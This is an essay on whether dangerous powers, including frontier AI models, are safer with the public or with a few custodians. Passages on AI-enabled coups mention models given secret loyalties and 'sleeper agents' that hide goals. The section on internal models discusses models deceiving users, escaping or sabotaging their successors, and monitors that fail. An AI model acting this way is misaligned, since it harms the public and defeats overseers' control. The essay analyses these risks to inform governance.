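Persson and Savulescu imagine a more reliable method in a thought experiment first published in 2012. A computer called the God Machine monitors everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds without anybody noticing. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they explain that the machine intervenes only when someone is about to do something terrible, such as murder, torture or rape. The person then has a change of heart or forgets the idea. The machine ignores petty theft and tax evasion. They don't expect anyone to build it soon, if ever, but they want to know what would be wrong with it.

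Harris considers it horrific, and compares living under the machine to selling oneself into slavery. He places freedom in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it, and thinks that virtue is possible only for people who could have done wrong. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) also questions whether anything could be a moral enhancement if it stopped people from choosing for themselves to try to be good. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* argues that he often seems inconsistent about why the freedom to do wrong matters.

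Persson and Savulescu reply that the machine would never intervene with most people, who would decide against murder for the same reasons as they do now. Harris had likened a similar device in one of their earlier examples to a room that someone doesn't know is locked, and objected that this person isn't free to leave. Persson and Savulescu answer that someone who is happy to stay in the room still stays freely. In *Enharrisment*, they concede that the machine undermines a would-be murderer's freedom and so isn't moral enhancement in their sense, but they think the harm to victims matters far more. In a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, they add that the law already forbids serious crimes, so the machine would only make impossible what people weren't free to do anyway.

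Their reply to Harris succeeds, at least for the worst acts. We could not all share the liberty to kill everyone. Virtue does not depend on that liberty either, since hardly anyone today could destroy the world, and nobody thinks less of people's good deeds for that reason.

*Better living through chemistry* makes a better objection, based on Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination. Even if the machine never intervened, everybody would be at its mercy, like a slave whose kind master leaves him alone. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the list of acts the machine prevents. But they would also have the machine change the minds of any members who were about to legalise the killing of innocent people. That may be a good rule, but nobody could then correct the machine if its designers had defined "innocent" badly.

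### Rare, but not rare enough

If the God Machine worked, it would reduce p to zero without improving anyone's character. Real moral enhancement would only make misuse rarer. If all eight billion people had the device, p would have to fall by a factor of about 76 from the bottom of the estimated range, or about 760,000 from the top, to give them a 90% chance of getting through a century. For comparison, historians' estimates suggest that the murder rate in western Europe fell perhaps thirtyfold over the roughly five hundred years between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century, and better character was at most one of the causes.

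Any such treatment would also have to reach nearly everybody. Suppose it worked perfectly but 1% of humanity never took it. If those 80 million people were otherwise typical, they would use the device about eight times a year at the top of the range and once in 1,250 years at the bottom. They might well be more dangerous than average, since anyone who hoped to destroy the world would have good reason to avoid the treatment. Ćirković proposes deradicalising people instead, which needs no new medicine and is worth doing anyway, but it would also miss some people.

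Character matters more when only a few people have the power. Bostrom notes that a dangerous new technique may at first require special equipment and training, so only the staff of certain laboratories can use it. Screening applicants for those jobs more closely could noticeably reduce the risk for a few years, which might be long enough to prepare other protections.

The remedies are much more effective together, because their effects multiply. Suppose, generously, that sellers' checks exclude 99 out of 100 dangerous people, defences stop nine out of ten attempts by the rest, and better upbringing halves the number who try. Successful misuse then falls by a factor of 2,000. That would probably be enough to justify wide access to a technology that could kill a few dozen people at a time. If the device could kill everyone, there would still be one successful misuse about every 25,000 years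 at the bottom of the range for p, and one every two and a half years at the top.

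## Is it safer to leave such powers to a few?

When a dangerous technology is kept from the public, somebody usually still has it, perhaps a government, an army or the company that made it. Anthropic, for example, still had Mythos after deciding not to sell it to everybody. The few who keep such a power are its custodians, and they may misuse it too.

Suppose that a million people hold some dangerous power, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it in a given year. Now suppose instead that only ten custodians hold it and, pessimistically, that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance.

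| Holders | Chance that each misuses it in a year | Expected misuses a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million people | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 10 custodians | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |

The public misuses the power about once a year and the custodians about once a century, even though each custodian is a thousand times more likely to misuse it than a member of the public. The expected harm is equal if a custodian's misuse is 100 times as bad. For instance, if each private misuse would kill 50 people, custodians are safer unless each of their misuses would kill more than 5,000.

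A custodian can easily do 100 times as much harm as a private individual, even with the same weapon. The police usually stop a private killer within hours, but a government that commands the police can go on killing for years. If a single misuse would kill everyone, though, no custodian could do 100 times as much harm, except perhaps by inflicting something worse than death. So the comparison favours custodians most clearly when the power is most destructive.

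The number of holders is the only input we know even roughly. The annual misuse rate of one in a million assumed for the public comes from airline pilots, and is probably too high for a power that would kill everybody. Counting only the official custodians can also miss other holders. If ten laboratories each have a thousand employees who could take a germ home, there are really 10,000 holders. At one in a million each, the employees add 0.01 expected misuses a year, as many as the laboratories themselves. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for much of the Cold War the United States delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons several levels down the chain of command. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point had all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

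For the custodians' own chance of abuse, and for how bad it would be, the best evidence is what governments have done.

### What governments have done

The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments killed about 170 million people outside battle between 1900 and 1987. At the worldwide murder rate of 2021, private individuals would have killed about 14 million people over the same period.

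Rummel's total is probably much too high. He often took a middle value from a wide range of published estimates, some of them implausible, and historians who have worked in the archives put the Soviet death toll far below his 62 million. Even a third of his total, though, would be about four times the number of murders.

The comparison is unfair to governments in one way, because it leaves out the murders they prevent. Private people would probably kill one another more often without police and courts. That is a good argument for having governments, but it doesn't show that they can safely have every power.

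The killings were also unevenly spread. By Rummel's count, three regimes (the Soviet Union, Communist China and Nazi Germany) committed about 70% of them. He blamed unchecked power and thought that democracies rarely kill their own citizens in large numbers, though they have killed a great many foreign civilians from the air. More recently, the Early Warning Project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, has found that a new mass killing of at least a thousand civilians starts in one or two countries in a typical year, or roughly one country in a hundred. These killings mostly start during civil wars or under dictators, and the killers are sometimes rebels. A yearly chance of one in a thousand therefore looks optimistic for an average government and may be about right for a well-run one.

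Nuclear weapons are the closest thing to a real test of leaving a dangerous power to a few. The nine states that have them have held them for a combined total of nearly 500 years, and one state has used them in war, in 1945. People still argue about whether that was an abuse. The record since then fits a one-in-a-thousand chance that a given state uses them in a given year, but with a little luck it would also fit one in two hundred. Bostrom mentions an estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war during the Cold War. He also mentions scholars, such as Kenneth Waltz, who think the danger was always very low.

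In the United States, the president can order a nuclear strike without the agreement of Congress, the defence secretary or anyone else. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but they would have only minutes to decide whether it was illegal. Planners gave the president this power partly because Soviet missiles could arrive within half an hour, and partly because they wanted a civilian, not a general, to decide. Two officers at a missile site have to turn their keys together, which guards against a launch by one deranged officer but doesn't stop a deranged president from ordering one. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the air force discharged him.

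### A custodian who never abuses the power

Republican philosophers such as Pettit think that leaving such powers to a few custodians takes some freedom from everyone else, even if every custodian behaves perfectly. On this view, people at the mercy of kind custodians are in the same position as the slave of a kind master. Someone who counts only actual interference as a loss of freedom would say that people lose none until the custodians interfere.

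Giving everyone the power would at least make people equal, but it wouldn't make any of them safe. In the city where a million people each keep a doomsday device, every resident is at the mercy of a million others instead of ten.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit distinguishes two ways to prevent domination. One is to give people comparable powers, so that each can resist the others. The other is to set up an authority that protects everyone and is itself kept under control. He prefers the second. The case for it is especially strong with weapons of mass destruction, because comparable powers protect people only from those who fear retaliation. They would not protect anyone from Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

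The answer depends largely on what the power is for. A germ that would kill everyone is just as deadly if other people have one too, but a power to rule people works only if they lack it. An army of robots would make its owner a dictator if nobody else had robots, but would give him little power over others if everybody did. Spreading a technology can therefore protect people against subjugation while making destruction more likely. Much of the disagreement about who should hold such powers comes from people who have only one of these dangers in mind.

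### Watching everyone

Bostrom thinks that if someone discovered an easy way to destroy a city, governments would have to watch people closely enough to stop anyone who began to prepare an attack. He considers it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from such an attack. One in a million over an adult life of sixty years is about one in 60 million a year, which is towards the upper end of the range for p.

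Bostrom imagines an intensive form of surveillance that he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI systems would classify what the wearer is doing and send anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who could question the wearer or dispatch the police. The system would blur intimate body parts. If it cost about $140 per person each year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP, and he thinks it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

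He also mentions preventive detention. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, and he is probably right. But those people would lose far more than the goldsmith who had to give up her acid, and the government would owe them a great deal in return.

Bostrom says that the possibility of a black ball is a reason to build all this, which we must weigh against other reasons. He does not say that we should build any of it, all things considered. He argues against waiting until somebody finds such a technology, because the warning might be only days or hours, while the system would take years to build. A government could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a bad government would only have to switch it on.

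The economist Bryan Caplan explains why a tyranny with such powers could be worse than earlier ones. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, he argues that totalitarian regimes softened mainly when leaders died and their successors, who could see that freer countries were richer, lost faith in the system. Better surveillance would make it easier to find dissenters, including those near the top, and longer lifespans would delay succession. Under a world government, there would be no freer countries for successors to compare with their own.

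Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He says these are guesses, but they show how much he thinks the risk depends on the number of independent countries. Bostrom's full remedy includes some form of strong global governance, because a single country that refused to watch its citizens could let someone release a plague. So the protection Bostrom thinks we may need against individuals would bring the condition Caplan fears most, which is rule by a single world government.

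Bostrom has two answers. A careful project begun in calm times might forestall a reckless one begun in a panic, and so make totalitarianism less likely overall. Engineers could also design the system to work only with the permission of several independent parties and to show each official only what they need to see. Both are possible, but if the system had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of turning into a permanent tyranny, there would be nearly a 10% chance of that within a century. That risk may be acceptable once somebody has found a recipe for ruin, but until then it is too high, especially since Bostrom's more modest suggestions, such as tracking dangerous materials and monitoring the staff of certain laboratories, would reduce some of the same danger without requiring everybody to be watched.

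### Should everyone have AI?

In AI, this argument began publicly with the founding of OpenAI in December 2015. In its announcement, OpenAI said AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and, in the spirit of liberty, widely and evenly distributed. Elon Musk, a co-founder, told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could have superpowers. Sam Altman, another co-founder, added that most people are good, and that many AIs would together restrain the occasional bad actor, as humanity does now.

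Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, answered within a week with a story about the atomic bombs that H. G. Wells imagined in 1914. Elites fear that whichever country gets the bomb first will rule the world. They then discover a bomb that needs no uranium and that anybody can build from Model T Ford parts. If the builder makes a mistake, it blows up the hemisphere. Delighted that no country can monopolise the bomb, the elites post the instructions to every household, and the world ends within a week.

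The elites in the story fear only subjugation and so bring about destruction. Alexander applies the story to AI with two imaginary researchers. Dr. Good wants to test an AI carefully before running it, and Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has less to do, so he wins any fair race. The hope was that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give Dr. Good an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes every discovery, Dr. Amoral can use them at once, and the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everyone, which is close to the unilateralist's curse.

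*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, another early criticism, makes the same complaint about companies. It argues that by sharing its results, OpenAI would help create more competitors for DeepMind, then the leading laboratory, and that some of them might care less about safety.

Alexander conceded that openness would be valuable if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because it would keep anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only AI. His argument is strongest if AI improves suddenly or escapes its makers' control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, came to a similar view almost immediately. In January 2016 he emailed the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI.

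Altman's hope that the many good users will contain the few bad ones is reasonable for software but not for germs, because it depends on whether defence can keep up with attack. Supporters of open weights also argue, as *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports, that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". That is a real problem if criminals can get an equally good model elsewhere, but it is a much weaker argument against withholding a model that only one company has.

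### Seizing power without followers

Dictators have always needed other people to fire the guns, run the ministries and collect the taxes, and those people can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this protection. They consider future systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and describe three ways these systems could help a small group, or even one person, seize a country.

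A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. There would then be no conscripts to refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a general strike would achieve little if machines did the work.

The systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might instruct its models to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation would do the same to its successors. Years later an army might buy robots whose software descended from those models. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it, so the idea isn't pure speculation.

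Finally, a few people might have the best AI systems to themselves. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 one company could run millions or billions of copies of a system, each as capable as an expert and able to do at least a month's thinking in a day. The company's leaders might need to take over only part of an army to seize power, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

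The number of companies in that position could also fall. *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), an interview with a computing industry analyst, forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable computing power by 2028 because they can outbid everybody else. But custodians may lose exclusive control without meaning to. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the AI safety researcher gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He wants companies to pause until they can protect their models and research secrets, because China might otherwise steal them.

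Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power, so they give no value for the custodians' p. They suggest that some would consider it only if they saw a clear opportunity. This fits the evidence on private misuse, where ease seems to matter at least as much as character. The record of governments may therefore be too reassuring, because Hitler and Stalin needed hundreds of thousands of willing helpers and a future dictator might not need any.

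Most of the remedies they propose would divide power. Companies should share their most capable systems with several independent groups and check models for secret loyalties. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person should command enough of it to stage a coup. They would avoid merging the leading projects into one unless that was necessary to reduce other risks. Sharing with several groups falls far short of sharing with everybody, but it brings most of the benefit, because a few capable rivals are enough to restrain a would-be dictator.

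### Models that never leave the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that by late 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. They had struggled to control these models in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release them. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

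Internal use would keep the models away from millions of possible misusers, but it wouldn't protect anyone from the models themselves. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that badly designed experiments led to cyberattacks that summer on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. These were accidents, not misuse, and the models involved had not been released, so withholding them from the public couldn't have prevented the attacks. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted by Mills also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, calls for safeguards on risky internal uses as well as on public releases.

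Anthropic's chief executive had suggested that companies wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help develop a more capable one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would go further and require the company to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days first. He thinks that using AI to build better AI is the most dangerous thing anyone will ever do with it, so a company that doesn't trust the public with a model should be even more reluctant to use it for that purpose. He compares keeping such a model inside the company to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby.

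He also expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. Releasing a model takes a lot of work on safeguards, legal questions and features that researchers don't need, and it may provoke the public if each release threatens more jobs. A company that expects to get rich by reaching superintelligence first has less and less reason to release its models. Patel cites an estimate from a leaked investment letter that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year.

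His comparison works only if the worry is that the model will deceive its users or escape, since the place where it builds its successor is then the worst place for it. A model that would faithfully help anyone who asks for a plague may be quite safe with fifty vetted researchers and very dangerous with a hundred million customers. Patel replies that monitors that can't catch a customer making a weapon can't be trusted to catch a rogue model either. That seems right about monitors, but a company can also check its researchers, which it can't do for everybody.

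He does partly allow for this danger. His rule would let the public version have strong safeguards, so the company could use Mythos internally once Fable was on sale. The public would therefore still have less power than the company, and the rule would mainly let outsiders see how capable the models had become. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, finds the proposal convincing but doubts that 90 days of public use without incident would be good evidence that a model could safely build its successor. This doubt is well founded, because a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet gives the model no opportunity to sabotage its successor.

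### Dividing the power

Several arrangements let a few people hold a power but stop any one of them from using it alone. The simplest is a two-person rule, like the one for missile crews. If each of two officers has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to launch without orders, the chance that both are willing is one in a million. After the Germanwings crash, many airlines required two people in the cockpit at all times, although European regulators relaxed their advice the following year.

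Cryptographers can do something similar for any number of people. In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the secret might be the number 7. Someone draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and gives each holder one point on it. A holder with only one point learns nothing about the secret, because lines through that point cross the axis at every height. Any two holders can combine their points to find the line and so the secret. With suitable curves instead of lines, the designer can require three or more holders.

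Suppose the ten custodians split a key so that using the power takes any three of them. If they are independent, the chance that at least three are willing to abuse it in the same year is about one in eight million, compared with one in a hundred that at least one is. In practice, the danger comes from anything that might make several of them willing at once, such as a war, an ideology or a persuasive leader like Aum's. If one abuse in ten came from something that influenced three custodians together, there would be an abuse about every thousand years rather than every hundred.

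With split keys, custodians who disagree or die can also block a rightful use. This is one reason presidents don't share the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Split keys also work better for stored secrets than for running machines. They can lock an AI model's file, but once the model is running, somebody has to approve what it does.

Outside audits make it harder for the few who hold such powers to hide abuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, and wants the law to require them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports on a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to make companies reveal how they use AI to develop new models. But an auditor who can only write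 reports can't stop abuse, and a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself at all, and notes that Amodei is proposing to set the pace for the industry while running its leading company.

Elected oversight would leave the decision to people the public can vote out. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a law barring the US government from using AI for certain sensitive purposes unless Congress passes an exception for the particular system. Each request for an exception would have to describe the system, its safeguards, who may use it and for what. By republican standards this is better than an audit, because the custodians would need permission as well as good behaviour. But Congress is slow, and a majority loyal to the president might approve anything. The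 plan also covers only the government's AI, so it would not restrain the head of a company. For companies, LawAI wants mandatory incident reports, a power to investigate incidents and a better view of how companies use their own models.

The remaining option is for nobody to build the technology, which would protect people from misuse by both the public and the custodians. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks it will take many years to make superintelligent AI safe. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears authoritarian states would build the technology first, and believes careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts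 this more than he argues for it.

Their disagreement about feasibility depends largely on whether countries could catch one another cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, secretly employed tens of thousands of people to make them. Frontier AI should be easier to inspect, because training it takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide. That advantage will last only until somebody works out how to train an equally dangerous model on much less equipment.

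## Who decides today who may use the strongest AI?

A few American companies and the US government decide who may use most of the strongest AI models. They worked out the current arrangements in a hurry between April and October 2026.

### April: a model for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public because, it said, the model was too good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* quotes the company's claim that Mythos could do this in "every major operating system and every major web browser" if a user asked.

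Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. The programme began with about 50 partners and in early June added about 150 more in over fifteen countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The new partners included power, water and telecom companies. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports Anthropic's estimate that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. An independent researcher, however honest, could hardly qualify if partners are chosen by how many people an attack on them would affect.

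OpenAI had the same worry but let people apply for access. It had checked individuals' identities online since February through a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In mid-April the company added higher tiers with stricter checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that people in the highest tier would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work.

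### June: an order, a directive and a delayed launch

The US government had so far mostly tested models. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Participation was voluntary, and under its terms the order could not be read as authorising a mandatory licence. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the order, and Sam Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right". But Just Security, another legal publication, pointed out that the order did not define a trusted partner or set the terms on which anyone else would get a model.

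A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign person. Under American export rules, sharing a technology with a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, so the directive also covered, for example, a French engineer working in Chicago. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, explain that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, ending three days of public access to Fable.

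Many security experts thought the government had no good reason for this. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), found no risks that other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose. His criticism is about Fable, which has safeguards, and leaves open whether Mythos was dangerous. Even David Sacks, a Trump adviser who accused Anthropic's chief executive of alarming everyone, said there was "some truth" in the company's statements about Mythos.

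On 26 June OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and said that at the government's request only a small group could use it for now. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the group was about 20 customers, all approved by the administration. OpenAI didn't think Sol crossed its own threshold for dangerous capabilities, but admitted that combining the model with other tools could create unforeseen risks. It objected to making such a process "the long-term default". Altman, who had praised the executive order three weeks earlier, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned an open one.

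The same day, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies, while Fable stayed unavailable. Officials may have based the decision on who would use each model, since Mythos went to a few vetted organisations, while Fable, though it is the safer version, would have been open to anybody with an account.

Public access to Fable returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the directive, according to the technology site tbreak, which cites Anthropic's product page. A week later the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

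Both restrictions on the public were short. Anthropic was under a legal order, while OpenAI had only received a request. But OpenAI had an open launch ready and had just seen the government take its main rival's models off the market, so it probably didn't think it could safely refuse. If so, the request prevented the sale as effectively as an order would have.

### July to October: lists and rules that outsiders can't read

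*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 17 July 2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the matter to report that the government had begun to choose which companies and other organisations could use the newest models. Previously, Anthropic chose the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI chose the members of Daybreak, its own group of security partners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) connects the change with Gold Eagle, a programme that Anthropic describes as a coordinated effort to fix software flaws.

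A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' AI releases. That doesn't quite contradict the report, which was mainly about who gets a model early, not whether a company may release it. Anthropic's August statement, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), supports part of the report. In it, the company said it was expanding access through Glasswing in collaboration with the US government. So officials have some part in the process, though "collaboration" could mean anything from giving advice to removing names from a list.

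The administration finished the detailed framework for its voluntary reviews by 1 August and then kept it secret. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies may submit closed models, whose files they keep private, and that the government reviews them under agreed security terms. The framework explicitly does not restrict open models that are already out. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed the framework to selected technology companies, and that smaller and open-source developers were largely absent. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published.

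Companies also wanted to know how to become trusted partners, because partners could use new models before their competitors. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* calls membership perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and describes widespread confusion about it outside the administration.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls all this a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October. He argues that after the directive against Anthropic, every other company knew what might happen if it turned down a request, though he doesn't claim that any single step created the system. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but he wants Congress to write the rules and courts to be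 able to review the decisions. Saif Khan, an adviser in the Biden administration, blamed a lack of preparation and called the system "almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS quotes.

"Licensing" fairly describes the pressure on companies, but it makes the system sound more orderly than it is. A company that wants early access to a frontier model can't read the framework, whereas a hobbyist who wants strong nitric acid can at least look up what the licensing office will consider.

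### What an ordinary person can use in December 2026

No American order now stops Anthropic from selling Fable to the public. To use Fable 5.2, a person needs an account and must pay $8 for every million tokens the model reads and $40 for every million it writes. Tokens are fragments of words, and a million make roughly 750,000 English words. Reading a 100,000-word novel costs about a dollar and writing a 1,000-word answer about five cents, though a long programming job can use far more tokens. Subscribers to Pro, the lowest individual paid plan, must buy extra credits to use Fable. Those on the more expensive Max and Ultra plans can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it.

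Mythos costs the same, so the difference between the versions is their safeguards. At release, Fable 5 automatically passed risky requests to a weaker model. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* quotes Anthropic as saying that this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes with harmless requests. Version 5.1 was more permissive. According to tbreak, it would look for flaws in a program's source code but still refused to write attack code or do penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its defences).

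Someone who wants to test a home network will soon run into these limits. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which the company revised in October, lets individuals apply for the lowest of three tiers, and that tier includes Mythos, though the company's announcement of Mythos 5.2 mentions only organisations as possible applicants.

Applicants need a paid plan and a passport, driving licence or other official photo ID, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. They then describe their security work and accept the terms. The company aims to answer within two days, and anyone it turns down can reapply after a week. The scheme is meant for people who do security work, such as independent researchers, maintainers of open-source software and "bug bounty hunters", who earn rewards for reporting flaws.

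Approval for this tier, called Defense Access, wouldn't completely solve the home-network problem either. It covers work such as studying malicious software and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Penetration testing belongs to the next tier, Red Team Access, which only organisations can join. They must run background checks, confirm that someone in authority has approved each test, and show evidence of their testers' experience. The strictest tier, Specialized Access, is for teams that test systems such as power grids and those banks use to transfer money. Anthropic and the US government review every application for it together.

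Every tier of approved access forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, among other things. Approval for security work leaves the biology safeguards in place, and biologists have to apply to a separate programme. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts to Mythos and its responses for 30 days to check for misuse. The company can reduce or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

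People can also benefit from Mythos without using it themselves. Since August, a product called Claude Security has offered business customers scans of their own code by Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't give the model other instructions. Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access, because an attacker can't steer the model towards something harmful. It is also paying for $35 million worth of use by organisations that help secure open-source software. People who never apply for access may get some of these repairs in ordinary software updates.

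### How the three companies' schemes compare

Google also restricts access to its security models. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced 3.5 Flash Cyber and offered it only to governments and trusted partners, to give defenders a head start. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* presents its wider scheme, the Fairwind Program, as a service for a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security companies.

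| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak Trusted Access | Fairwind Program |
| Way in for individuals | Apply for the lowest tier | Verify identity and apply | None announced |
| What decides approval | Identity, security work and, in higher tiers, the organisation's record and security | Identity, risk, purpose and likely benefit to others' security | Selection as a partner, with "due diligence checks" |
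| What approved users get | Mythos, and fewer refusals from other models | Fewer refusals, with separate approval for some models | Gemini models made for security work |

OpenAI's scheme is the closest to Anthropic's. OpenAI says approved people can turn on "reduced refusals" with a switch in its programming app. The company also considers how much an applicant could improve other people's security, which favours someone who maintains a widely used program over someone protecting only their own systems.

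Both companies try to stop approved customers from passing on their access. OpenAI's earlier rules barred customers from extending it to outsiders. Anthropic requires separate approval for work done for clients, and it doesn't yet approve any product that would let an approved firm's own customers give the model instructions directly. Without these restrictions, one approved firm could undo the vetting by reselling Mythos to anybody.

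### Users and governments abroad

Anthropic and OpenAI refused to serve some countries before 2026, including China and Russia. The June directive was much broader because it treated allies the same as adversaries. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

Foreign customers could use Fable again from July, but Mythos came back more slowly. When the export controls ended, Anthropic restored it to "a set of US organizations", according to the company's page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The present scheme seems open to foreigners, since Anthropic accepts national identity cards from applicants, which the United States doesn't issue.

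Some foreign governments can also examine the strongest models. The British government's AI Security Institute tested two of OpenAI's models in the autumn. But Conner says it is an open question whether the secret American framework limits what companies may share with other governments. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries without a frontier developer have access only as long as the country that produces the models allows it. They recommend that such countries negotiate guarantees and keep open-weight models as a fallback.

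### The evidence that the models are dangerous

Most of the evidence for restricting these models comes from tests in which they attack simulated company networks. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. According to the report, in eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on one such attack to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt.

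Anthropic had an interest in making Mythos sound impressive, so outside checks matter. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't tell whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding them. This somewhat supports Anthropic's caution, because skill at exploiting flaws helps attackers more than defenders, who can repair a flaw once they have found it.

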